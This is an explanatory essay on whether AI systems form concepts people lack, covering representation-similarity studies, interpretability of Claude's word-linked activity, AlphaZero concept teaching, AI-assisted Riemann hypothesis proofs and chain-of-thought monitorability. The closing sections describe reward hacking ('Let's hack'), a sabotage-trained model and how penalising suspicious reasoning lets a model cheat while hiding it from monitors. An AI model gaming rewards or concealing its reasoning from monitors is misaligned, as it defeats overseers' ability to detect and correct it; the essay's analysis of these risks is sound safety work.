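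In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report a similar structure in three mid-sized language models. They describe each number as a point on a helix, like a position on a spiral staircase. Height corresponds to the number's size, and the position around the circle repeats at regular intervals. A circle that repeats every ten numbers tracks the last digit. On that circle, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, where 5 is. Adding angles would therefore be one way to get the last digit of 36 + 59. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't establish exactly how the models combine two helices, so this account is less complete than the one for the small network.

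Language models arrange other things in circles besides numbers. Engels and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, and evidence that models calculate with them.

### Whether networks agree with one another

Recovering methods one at a time is slow, so researchers also compare whole networks. Huh and colleagues' claim that networks are converging depends on such comparisons.

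To compare two networks, researchers show them the same items, for example a thousand photographs to one and their captions to the other. Each network produces a long list of numbers for each item. Researchers then compare how the items relate to each other in each network. They can't compare the lists entry by entry, because the third number in one network's list has nothing to do with the third in the other's.

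A *global* measure uses all the relations at once. In a common one, centred kernel alignment, $K_{ij}$ is how similar the first network makes items $i$ and $j$, measured relative to the average item, and $L_{ij}$ is the same for the second network. The score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

and equals 1 when the two tables of similarities match perfectly, apart from their overall scale. A *local* measure looks only at each item's closest neighbours. For every photograph it lists the ten nearest others in one network, does the same for the captions in the other network, and reports what share of the neighbours appears on both lists.

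*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two features of large networks can raise these similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common.

One is width, the number of entries in each list. Suppose that both networks produce pure random noise, with $d$ entries for each of $n$ items. When $d$ is large, each item is very similar to itself and hardly similar to anything else. That is true in both networks, so their tables match to a considerable extent. For the simplest kind of noise, the expected score is roughly

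$$\frac{d/n}{1 + d/n}$$

which is 0.5 when there are as many entries as items and 0.89 when there are eight times as many. In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated, $d/n$ ran from 0.19 to 8. Real activity is less random than this, which reduces the effect without removing it. The local measure hardly suffers from it at all. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, two unrelated networks share $10/1023$ of their neighbours on average, or about 1 per cent, however wide they are.

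The other is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 such pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 1,600 about 3.4. The real difference is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper networks still tend to get higher best scores by chance.

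More capable networks tend to be both wider and deeper. They could therefore seem to converge as they improve even if they didn't.

The remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that a photograph of a harbour might go with a sentence about a violinist, and then repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Any similarity that remains must be due to chance. After many shuffles, Gröger and colleagues take the score $\tau$ that chance exceeds only 5 per cent of the time and treat it as the new zero:

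$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if $\tau$ is 0.4, and 0 if $\tau$ is 0.6.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, the global score rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. The correction reduced that correlation to 0.45, and the correlation for another global measure fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with networks trained on video.

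Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place things. Two networks might both place ferries near tugs and canoes but differ in the distance from boats to buildings. They say this refines Huh and colleagues' hypothesis rather than refuting it, because networks that matched on every distance would also match on neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is also consistent with some global convergence, though it is much weaker evidence than 0.86 seemed to be.

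*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that larger vision models agree more with language models on both local and global structure, as long as the test of agreement is loose. When similarities had to match to within 0.01, only about 5 per cent of the agreement remained for either type of structure. So the models may share a broad arrangement of things that extends beyond close neighbours, but they do not share exact distances.

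The surviving agreement is probably the more important part for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is about which categories minds form, not how far apart they place them. An overseer who had found a concept in one model would have some reason to expect a similar cluster in the next, but little reason to expect a precise threshold to carry over. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* warns that even shared neighbours don't establish a single underlying reality, for the reasons already given about frogs and flies. The language models Gröger and colleagues compared, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, are also far weaker than those of 2026.

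### Whether networks agree with people

Machines could group things the same way as each other but differently from people. Psychologists find out which things people treat as similar by repeatedly showing them three pictures, such as a spoon, a ladle and a trumpet, and asking which is the odd one out. Researchers can run the same test on a network by checking which two pictures it represents most alike.

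Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* and found that vision networks failed to capture all the levels at which people organise things. People use fine categories, such as breeds of dog, and coarse ones, such as animals and tools. The networks were weaker on the coarse distinctions. This resembles Gröger and colleagues' result for pairs of networks, in which close neighbours matched better than the overall layout.

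Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained one network to imitate people's odd-one-out answers and used it to adjust several others. The adjusted networks agreed more with people, including about which questions were hard. They also did better on other tasks and with unfamiliar images. The human arrangement therefore seems useful to a machine as well, as Wentworth would expect. But the networks needed human judgements to reach it, because ordinary training hadn't produced it.

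Evidence of a match also comes from less visual subjects, such as smell and emotion. Pierucci and colleagues describe a network that maps molecules by smell, placing those that smell alike to people close together. The same map predicts how the sense organs, brains and behaviour of distantly related animals respond to those molecules. They also cite Zhao and colleagues, who used language models' predictions to recover a tree of emotions, with broad emotions dividing into narrower ones, and found more complex trees in larger models.

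These comparisons depend on the measure, as comparisons between machines do. Gröger and colleagues cite work by Soni and colleagues in which the choice of similarity measure could completely change which models looked most like the brain. More fundamentally, an odd-one-out test only covers distinctions that people can make. A network could give the human answer every time and still use further distinctions that the test doesn't cover.

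### What a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigate which internal activity in Anthropic's Claude models corresponds to words. For a given word, they look for the pattern of activity that makes a model more likely to say it, either immediately or later.

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the list of numbers that layer $\ell$ of the model produces for position $t$ in the text. Gurnee and colleagues work out how a small change to that list would alter the final layer at the same position and every later one, $t'$, and average the result over 1,000 passages of text:

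$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average captures what an activity pattern generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than its effect in one passage. To get a ranked list of words, the researchers apply $J_\ell$ to the model's activity at any moment, then apply the step that normally turns the final layer's activity into words. They use the term *J-space* for the activity that can be accounted for by combining a few activity patterns, each corresponding to a word.

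Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the phrase nor the answer, but it appears on the list partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, this kind of replacement produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

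The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, and typically only about 25 word patterns are active at once. The experiments don't support the conclusion that the rest consists of thoughts that can't be put into words.

Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activity after requests such as "Tell me about X", where X was a familiar thing, and compared it with the average for 100 other things. Only 6 to 7 per cent of the resulting pattern lay in the J-space, although the whole pattern was part of the model's representation of that familiar thing. The share of activity outside the J-space is therefore not a count of unfamiliar concepts.

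In another experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the words it was ready to say. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Part of the activity outside the J-space had been counting characters, a process anyone can understand. A separate search found that features outside the J-space mostly concerned grammar and similar bookkeeping.

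The small part of a representation inside the J-space does a disproportionate share of the reasoning. The researchers took 90 questions with a hidden step, built representations of that step without using their word patterns, and split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Replacing the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger outside part. The outside part's rate fell to 6 per cent when they also held the relevant part of the J-space fixed, so it had been affecting the answer mostly through the J-space.

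Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, reports that when the team removed a model's most active word patterns, it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. Deliberate reasoning therefore seems to depend on the part of the model's activity that corresponds to words, which is good news for anyone who wants to follow that reasoning. In a model that other researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, the words "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in this internal activity even when the model was answering ordinary programming requests.

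However, the method can only report words in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", the name for an attack hidden in text that a model reads, has no single entry, so it appears as two words that the reader must combine. A concept with no name might appear as several loosely related words, or not at all. A list containing "spider" and "legs" also doesn't show how the model relates them.

Gurnee and colleagues report that some of the lists make no sense to them. They don't know whether these lists are noise, represent concepts without single-word names, or have meaning they fail to recognise, and they haven't studied this systematically. In roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all the lists are unreadable. Most of the experiments used Claude models from late 2025. Other people can now repeat them on models with public weights, and the Hugging Face explainer *J-Space* goes through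 a small example with one of these models.

### Why searches find familiar concepts

Interpretability research mostly finds familiar concepts, partly because many of its methods require researchers to choose one first. To train a *probe*, a small program that learns to detect a property in a model's activity, someone has to supply examples labelled with that property. Another method, Network Dissection, compares parts of a vision network with a fixed vocabulary of objects, materials and colours. Pierucci and colleagues compare this pattern of findings to Fermi's question about why we see no sign of extraterrestrial life, since in both cases the absence of evidence may reflect where people have looked.

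An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model uses 500 familiar concepts, which people also have, and 500 unfamiliar ones, which they don't. If researchers find 40 per cent of the familiar concepts but only 1 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, they will find 200 familiar concepts and 5 unfamiliar ones, so 98 per cent of their discoveries will be familiar. If the model used 900 familiar concepts and 100 unfamiliar ones, the same detection rates would make that figure 99.7 per cent. The second model has a fifth as many unfamiliar concepts, but the two sets of discoveries would look almost the same.

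Human labels can also fit a model badly without anyone noticing. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours and personality traits that people had defined in advance. For each one, he compared the activity of Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, on answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. Adding the average difference to the model's activity is supposed to produce more of the behaviour. This worked reliably for some of the 36 but not others, and could have the opposite effect on individual questions.

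The method worked better when the examples of a behaviour all pointed in a similar direction. Braun attributes the failures to representations with a more complicated shape than a straight line. He may well be right, since models' representations of weekdays form a circle. But some of the labels, though natural to people, may instead group together things that the model treats separately. His results don't distinguish between these explanations, and even the second wouldn't require the model to have concepts that people lack.

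Methods that don't start from labels have a related problem. A *sparse autoencoder*, for example, splits a model's activity into features for people to name, much as in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which such features matched something recognisable in the input but had little effect on the model's computation, so a feature that people can name may be one the model barely uses.

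### A test for concepts without names

Pierucci and colleagues propose to reverse the usual order, by studying a structure inside the model first and asking what it means only afterwards. The structure would have to turn up repeatedly in different contexts. Researchers would then alter it and check whether something they can measure changes, such as the model's choice of tool or how often it refuses a request:

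$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z + \delta)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z))$$

Here $Z$ is the activity that makes up the structure, $Y$ is the measured result, and $do$ means the researchers set the activity themselves instead of waiting for it to occur.

Almost any large enough disturbance will change what a model does, so researchers would compare the effect of altering the structure with the effects of random alterations of the same size. They would also test the effect on new data, because a search through thousands of structures will turn up a few striking effects by chance. If the structure passed these tests but people's descriptions of it stayed vague or kept changing, it would be a candidate for an alien concept.

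Researchers can also study a structure by its position. They might establish which other representations lie near it, which changes in the input don't affect it, and what happens as its activity gradually increases. That would let them predict and perhaps control its effects before they knew what it represented.

A structure inside a model could seem strange to people and still be understandable. One of Pierucci and colleagues' hypothetical structures makes distant words in a text more likely to share a particular letter. The rule seems pointless to a person, but it can be stated in a sentence. A set of internal states that the model treats as interchangeable would be harder to understand if nobody could identify what they had in common.

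Pierucci and colleagues report no results from these tests, and all their examples of alien concepts are hypothetical. Parts of the procedure are already routine. Gurnee and colleagues reliably locate patterns, replace them and compare the effects with those of other patterns. But they start from words, so the patterns they find already have names. Their unreadable lists would be a good place to look for candidate alien concepts, once someone had ruled out noise.

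Even if the test succeeded, people could dispute whether its last condition had been met. People might fail to describe a structure because the tool had merged two ordinary concepts, or because nobody with the right expertise had looked. A chemist might recognise a pattern that puzzled programmers. The structure might also be a concept that nobody has yet but that people could learn. The only way to find out would be to try teaching it, as researchers have done with chess players and concepts from a chess program.

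## Whether people can learn what machines discover

People have been learning for years from machines that beat them at board games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players generally thought gave away too much territory at the side. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and it estimated that a person would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and the match, and professionals later explained the move using ideas Go players already had, saying that the stone gained influence over the centre.

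In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved noticeably after superhuman programs arrived, and players more often tried moves that nobody had played before. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the programs' recommendations, so the study is better evidence that people can use a machine's discoveries than that they understand them.

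### Teaching grandmasters

Chess provides a more direct test. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal activity for concepts that human players might not have, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters.

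Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its activity along a continuation it preferred with its activity along a worse one. Let $z_t^+$ be the list of activity levels $t$ moves into the better line, and $z_t^-$ the list at the same point in the worse line. In simplified form, they looked for a list of numbers $v$ that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^+ > v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t$$

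If we multiply $v$ by the activity, entry by entry, and add up the results, the score is therefore higher at every step of the better line. Many lists can do this, so the researchers chose one that relied on as little of the activity as possible. Each list chosen this way was a candidate concept, such as a plan that AlphaZero was following in one line but not in the other.

They then filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't seem to have the concept, trained it on a few positions where the concept mattered, and checked whether it chose better moves in other similar positions. To test novelty, they found the main patterns in AlphaZero's activity on its own games and on games between strong human players. They counted a concept as novel if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately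 than the patterns from human games did.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's preferred moves more often in the final set than in the first.

This evidence is encouraging but weak. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen. No comparison group practised on unrelated positions, so practice alone could explain some of the improvement. The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a player who had only learned to distrust the natural-looking move might have scored higher without grasping any particular concept.

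Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn from a few examples. This was sensible given how little of the grandmasters' time they had, but it also means we can't infer from the study what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position, because it never learned the conventions of human play. If so, much of what the grandmasters learned was to use familiar ideas in positions where they would not normally have used them. The grandmasters also had decades of expertise to build on, and an overseer who has to judge an AI's plan for a power grid or a drug trial may have much less.

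### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, but people usually find a concept easier to discuss and pass on once it has a name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people should coin words for machine concepts, and for human concepts they want to convey to machines more precisely. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to carry information.

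A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. To teach a model a new word, the researchers add one new list, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and adjust the new list until requests containing the word produce the intended behaviour. They showed that one invented word could control the length of a model's answers and another could make its answers more varied.

Both of those concepts were already familiar to people. Finding out what a word means to the model is harder. In a second paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe the new words in ordinary language. They then replaced each invented word with the model's own description and checked whether the model behaved the same way.

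Sometimes the description worked even though it made little sense to a person. The researchers call such descriptions machine-only synonyms, because their words seem unrelated to the concept but affect the model in a similar way. An explanation can therefore pass a test on a machine and still teach a person nothing. A new word helps people only if they also learn when it applies, which may take the kind of practice the grandmasters had.

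### How mathematicians absorbed the results of 2026

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) suggests that mathematics may have had its own move 37 on 20 November 2026. By then, AI systems had been producing notable proofs for six months, and mathematicians had absorbed some of these proofs much better than others.

The newsletter Understanding AI dates the start of this period to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a problem about distances between points. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a plane. Four points, for example, can form two equilateral triangles that share a side, so that five of the six pairs are one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the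 number of points. The model disproved this, and mathematicians then rewrote its argument so that other mathematicians could learn why the result was true.

Several of the later results concern the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It is about the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero lies on the line where the real part is $1/2$. The position of the zeros determines how closely a standard formula estimates the number of primes.

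In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on a related question. A staff member who isn't a mathematician had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas without success, then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it combined two recent lines of work with a paper from 2000 to raise the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the argument and restated it more concisely for experts.

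Other researchers soon built on it. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September that the share is more than two thirds, and a paper by Knausgård from October that raises the figure to 67.35 per cent.

The *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* is the weaker claim that none of the zeros has a real part above some fixed boundary less than 1. OpenAI included a proof among the hundreds of results it released on 6 October. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) explains that one manuscript puts the boundary at 7/8, while another, which people edited for readability, proves a weaker boundary of 11/12.

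The difference between 7/8 and the full hypothesis is large. If no zero has a real part above $a$, the error in the estimated number of primes up to $x$ is at most about $x^a$, ignoring smaller factors. There are about $5 \times 10^{77}$ primes below $10^{80}$. A boundary of 7/8 limits the error to roughly $10^{70}$, and the full hypothesis limits it to roughly $10^{40}$.

Specialists could learn the method an AI used to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and they had begun to explain the proof within two weeks. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof relied on hidden connections between old concepts, whereas mathematicians had long expected it to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose earlier work with Maksym Radziwiłł supplied some of the techniques, described it as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas.

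People also soon used OpenAI's October results, and *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several examples. Alex Kontorovich developed a direct formal proof of the 11/12 boundary, Baiying Liu formalised a refinement of the 7/8 result, and a researcher named Murphy used OpenAI's result in proofs about a different part of number theory. Extending an argument or applying it elsewhere is better evidence of understanding than repeating it, although AI tools may have done some of this work.

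By contrast, the number theorist Dongryul Kim didn't know whether anyone yet understood OpenAI's proof about the Hodge conjecture. That may be because the proof contains an idea no mathematician has, because few people have the right expertise, or because those who do had not had time to read it. The quasi-Riemann proof would have looked much the same in its first few days. Experts are also likely to explain the most familiar results first, so we can't infer much about the rest from the early successes.

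### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced in a four-page note on his website that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published the argument only as a formal proof in Lean, with no conventional proof.

Alpöge chose the general approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces it to a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method takes a polynomial, such as $x^3 - 2x + 1$, and makes it vanish many times over at each of the points he wants to count. A polynomial can only vanish as many times as its degree allows. If one of degree $D$ vanishes at least $m$ times over at each of $N$ points, and isn't zero everywhere, then

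$$N m \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

For example, with a degree of 100 and 20 repetitions at each point, there can be at most five points. Stepanov used derivatives, from calculus, to prove the repetitions. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so applying this approach to the original hypothesis requires a substitute for them.

Alpöge found one in a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. His note credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested the square root of a quantity $X$ in the argument. The timeline in Alpöge's note covers October and November, ending on 16 November with a generalised version of the hypothesis.

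Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that his summary of them might make no sense. In a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the two to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, and Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof its author didn't fully understand.

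The proof ran to about 17.4 million lines. A person spending ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need more than 16 years to read it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. They expressed full confidence that the proof was correct and said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of formal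 proof, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

### How the proof became shorter

In his note, Alpöge had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he said was too unreadable to publish. Three days later he said the page count was a joke, but some newspapers were still repeating it in December. The joke concerned only the written version, so it didn't affect the checks on the Lean code. Alpöge described the code as "full of garbage", according to Business Standard, and expected much of it to prove unnecessary.

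On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions of the formal proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the more compact one and found no errors.

Meanwhile, Rubinstein had begun to explain the mathematics with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Techno-Science (2026) reports that the second version of his account, dated 22 November, was still unfinished because several intermediate results had no readable proof. Two longer accounts followed, one by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki and one from the rh-lean-roadmap project. The Czech technology site Root.cz reports in *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* that AI did much of the work on both, and that as of 1 December no person had independently reviewed either in full.

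| Version | Produced by | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original formal proof | Alpöge with Claude | about 17.4 million lines |
| More readable formal proof | Sernau and colleagues with Claude | about 300,000 lines |
| Compact formal proof | Sernau and colleagues with Claude | about 76,000 lines |
| Explanation, unfinished | Rubinstein with three AI systems | 265 pages |
| Explanation | Naskręcki with AI | 1,155 pages |
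| Explanation | rh-lean-roadmap with AI | 1,687 pages |

Rubinstein breaks the main argument into 15 steps. According to Root.cz, a central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are divisible to a very high degree but can't be very large. These two requirements conflict. For example, the only whole number between minus one million and one million that is divisible by $2^{20}$, which is 1,048,576, is 0. The real argument is far more elaborate, but this part resembles Stepanov's, in which a polynomial can't vanish too many times unless it is zero everywhere.

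The steps also use elliptic curves, theta functions and a property called complex multiplication, all of which number theorists have studied for more than a century. In March Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The explanation so far fits the second possibility better, but parts of it are still missing, so it is too early to rule out the first.

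The method may already be leading to new results. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to further families of zeta functions. Its formal version compiles but assumes three outside results, and nobody had yet confirmed that these match the published theorems it cites.

### Why length is a poor guide

The compact version is about 230 times shorter than the original, and someone reading at the same speed could finish it in less than a month. Sernau and colleagues produced it in five days, during which the mathematics became no more familiar and nobody had a complete explanation of the proof. Most of the original's length came from how Alpöge and Claude had written it, so that length was never good evidence that the proof contained concepts people lack.

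Formal proofs of mathematics that people understand well can also be enormous. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in about 14 million lines. Andrew Wiles's proof, with a companion paper by Wiles and Richard Taylor, fills about 130 journal pages, and number theorists have studied and taught it for three decades. A formal version has to spell out much of the earlier mathematics that Wiles and Taylor take for granted. For the unit-distance result that mathematicians rewrote, Lean's website lists a formal proof of 1.2 million lines that people and AI produced together.

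Mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version the *de Bruijn factor* (explained in the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). The factor can be high because the human authors left out many routine steps or because the formal proof is longer than it needs to be, so a high factor isn't necessarily a sign of alien concepts.

Proofs by people can also be long. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, an independent mathematician named Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to about 900 pages. He had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI, and his approach was completely different from Claude's. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered the proof credible and without major gaps. If it holds up, mathematicians will have two proofs of the theorem, and Masullo's may be no quicker to read than an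 explanation of Claude's.

Short arguments can also be hard to understand. In 1914 Srinivasa Ramanujan published a formula for $1/\pi$ that fits on one line, but nobody proved it until the 1980s. The two versions by Sernau and colleagues are a smaller example, since the more readable one is about four times as long. A proof that uses a concept nobody has could also be short, because a powerful new concept would normally shorten a proof, just as multiplication saves writing out a long sum.

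### What would be better evidence

Researchers looking for new concepts could start with the definitions that a machine introduces in a formal proof and measure how much each one shortens it. Suppose that a definition takes 500 lines to set up and saves 50 lines in each of 2,000 places. Removing it would lengthen the proof by 99,500 lines, so it must capture something useful. If specialists in the relevant fields couldn't connect it with anything they knew, it would be a reasonable candidate for a new concept.

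Even then, people would have a definition to study. Alpöge's proof depends directly only on Mathlib, so every term in it can be traced back to definitions that people wrote or vetted. A formal proof can therefore contain a definition whose purpose nobody sees, but that definition can still be stated in human terms. To show that such a concept was beyond people, researchers would have to make a serious attempt to teach it to capable specialists and find that they still couldn't use it. Two weeks after publication is far too early to draw that conclusion from people's confusion, especially since the quasi-Riemann proof has already become clearer.

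Specialists may also struggle because a proof covers too many fields. Alpöge lacked expertise in some of the mathematics that Claude used, but other people have it. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Zador, maps the fields that several proofs draw on. It measures how evenly a proof's steps are spread across fields and how often a step in one field depends on a step in another. Zador warns that the map's details need checking, because a program generated it and he isn't a mathematician. The idea is still useful, because a well-chosen group might be able to explain every part of a proof that no single reader could follow.

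Another approach is to compare proofs of the same theorem. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) asks whether researchers can measure how different a machine's proof is from the way people argue. The measure would need a baseline, because two people can also prove a theorem in very different ways. If machine proofs were consistently much further from human proofs than human proofs are from one another, that would be good evidence that the methods differ, though the concepts might still be the same.

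The best evidence that people have learned a concept is that they can use it on new problems without the machine. The follow-up work on OpenAI's results suggests that some mathematicians can, but it is hard to tell how much help they had. A study like the one with grandmasters could settle this. Researchers would test mathematicians on problems that the new idea helps to solve, teach the idea to half the group and something unrelated to the other half, and then test everyone again without AI. The difference in improvement between the two halves would show how much people had learned from the idea itself.

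None of these methods would necessarily reveal how the machine found the proof. The Lean code records the finished argument, in which the length of the chain of theta lifts is the square root of $X$, but it needn't show what led Claude to try that length. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by studying AlphaZero's internal activity as well as its moves. For Claude's August result, Anthropic published detailed transcripts of Claude's work alongside the proof. These could help researchers understand how Claude reached the result, if what it wrote reflects how it reasoned.

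## Whether written reasoning stays readable

Developers use other AI systems, called monitors, to check a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from the model's readable reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

### Why models reason in words

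Language models learn from text that includes people's worked solutions and arguments, so when they write out intermediate steps, they tend to use words as people do. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4 could already use such steps productively, which led the company to train models specifically to reason this way.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that models also have little choice but to write out their reasoning on hard problems. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a *token* (a word or word-fragment). Results move only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late result in an early layer, the model has to write something down and read it back. If a network has 100 layers and each can perform one step that depends on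 the step before, a calculation with 1,000 such steps must pass through the written text at least nine times.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from propensity, a habit of writing down steps the model could have skipped. Necessity is the firmer basis for monitoring, since a model that needs the text can't simply stop writing it. But necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The model could in principle give words its own meanings, and some dangerous actions may not require much reasoning.

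In practice, models' written reasoning has been very informative. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that much of what investigators know about the attack on Hugging Face comes from reasoning that the agents wrote down.

### Why developers leave the reasoning alone

A developer who finds bad intentions in a model's reasoning might want to train them away. The danger is that training will remove the evidence and leave the behaviour. In the usual training of reasoning models, a program rewards the final answer $y$ to a question $x$ and ignores the chain of thought $c$. Training therefore increases the average of

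$$R(x, y)$$

in which $c$ doesn't appear. If the developer also penalises reasoning that looks suspicious to a monitor, training increases the average of

$$R(x, y) - \lambda M(c)$$

where $M(c)$ is the monitor's suspicion and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that cheating earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the penalty is 0.5. A model that cheats and writes about it now gets 0.5, which is worse than honesty, but a model that cheats without writing about it still gets 1. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI in which this kind of training made the reasoning a less faithful record.

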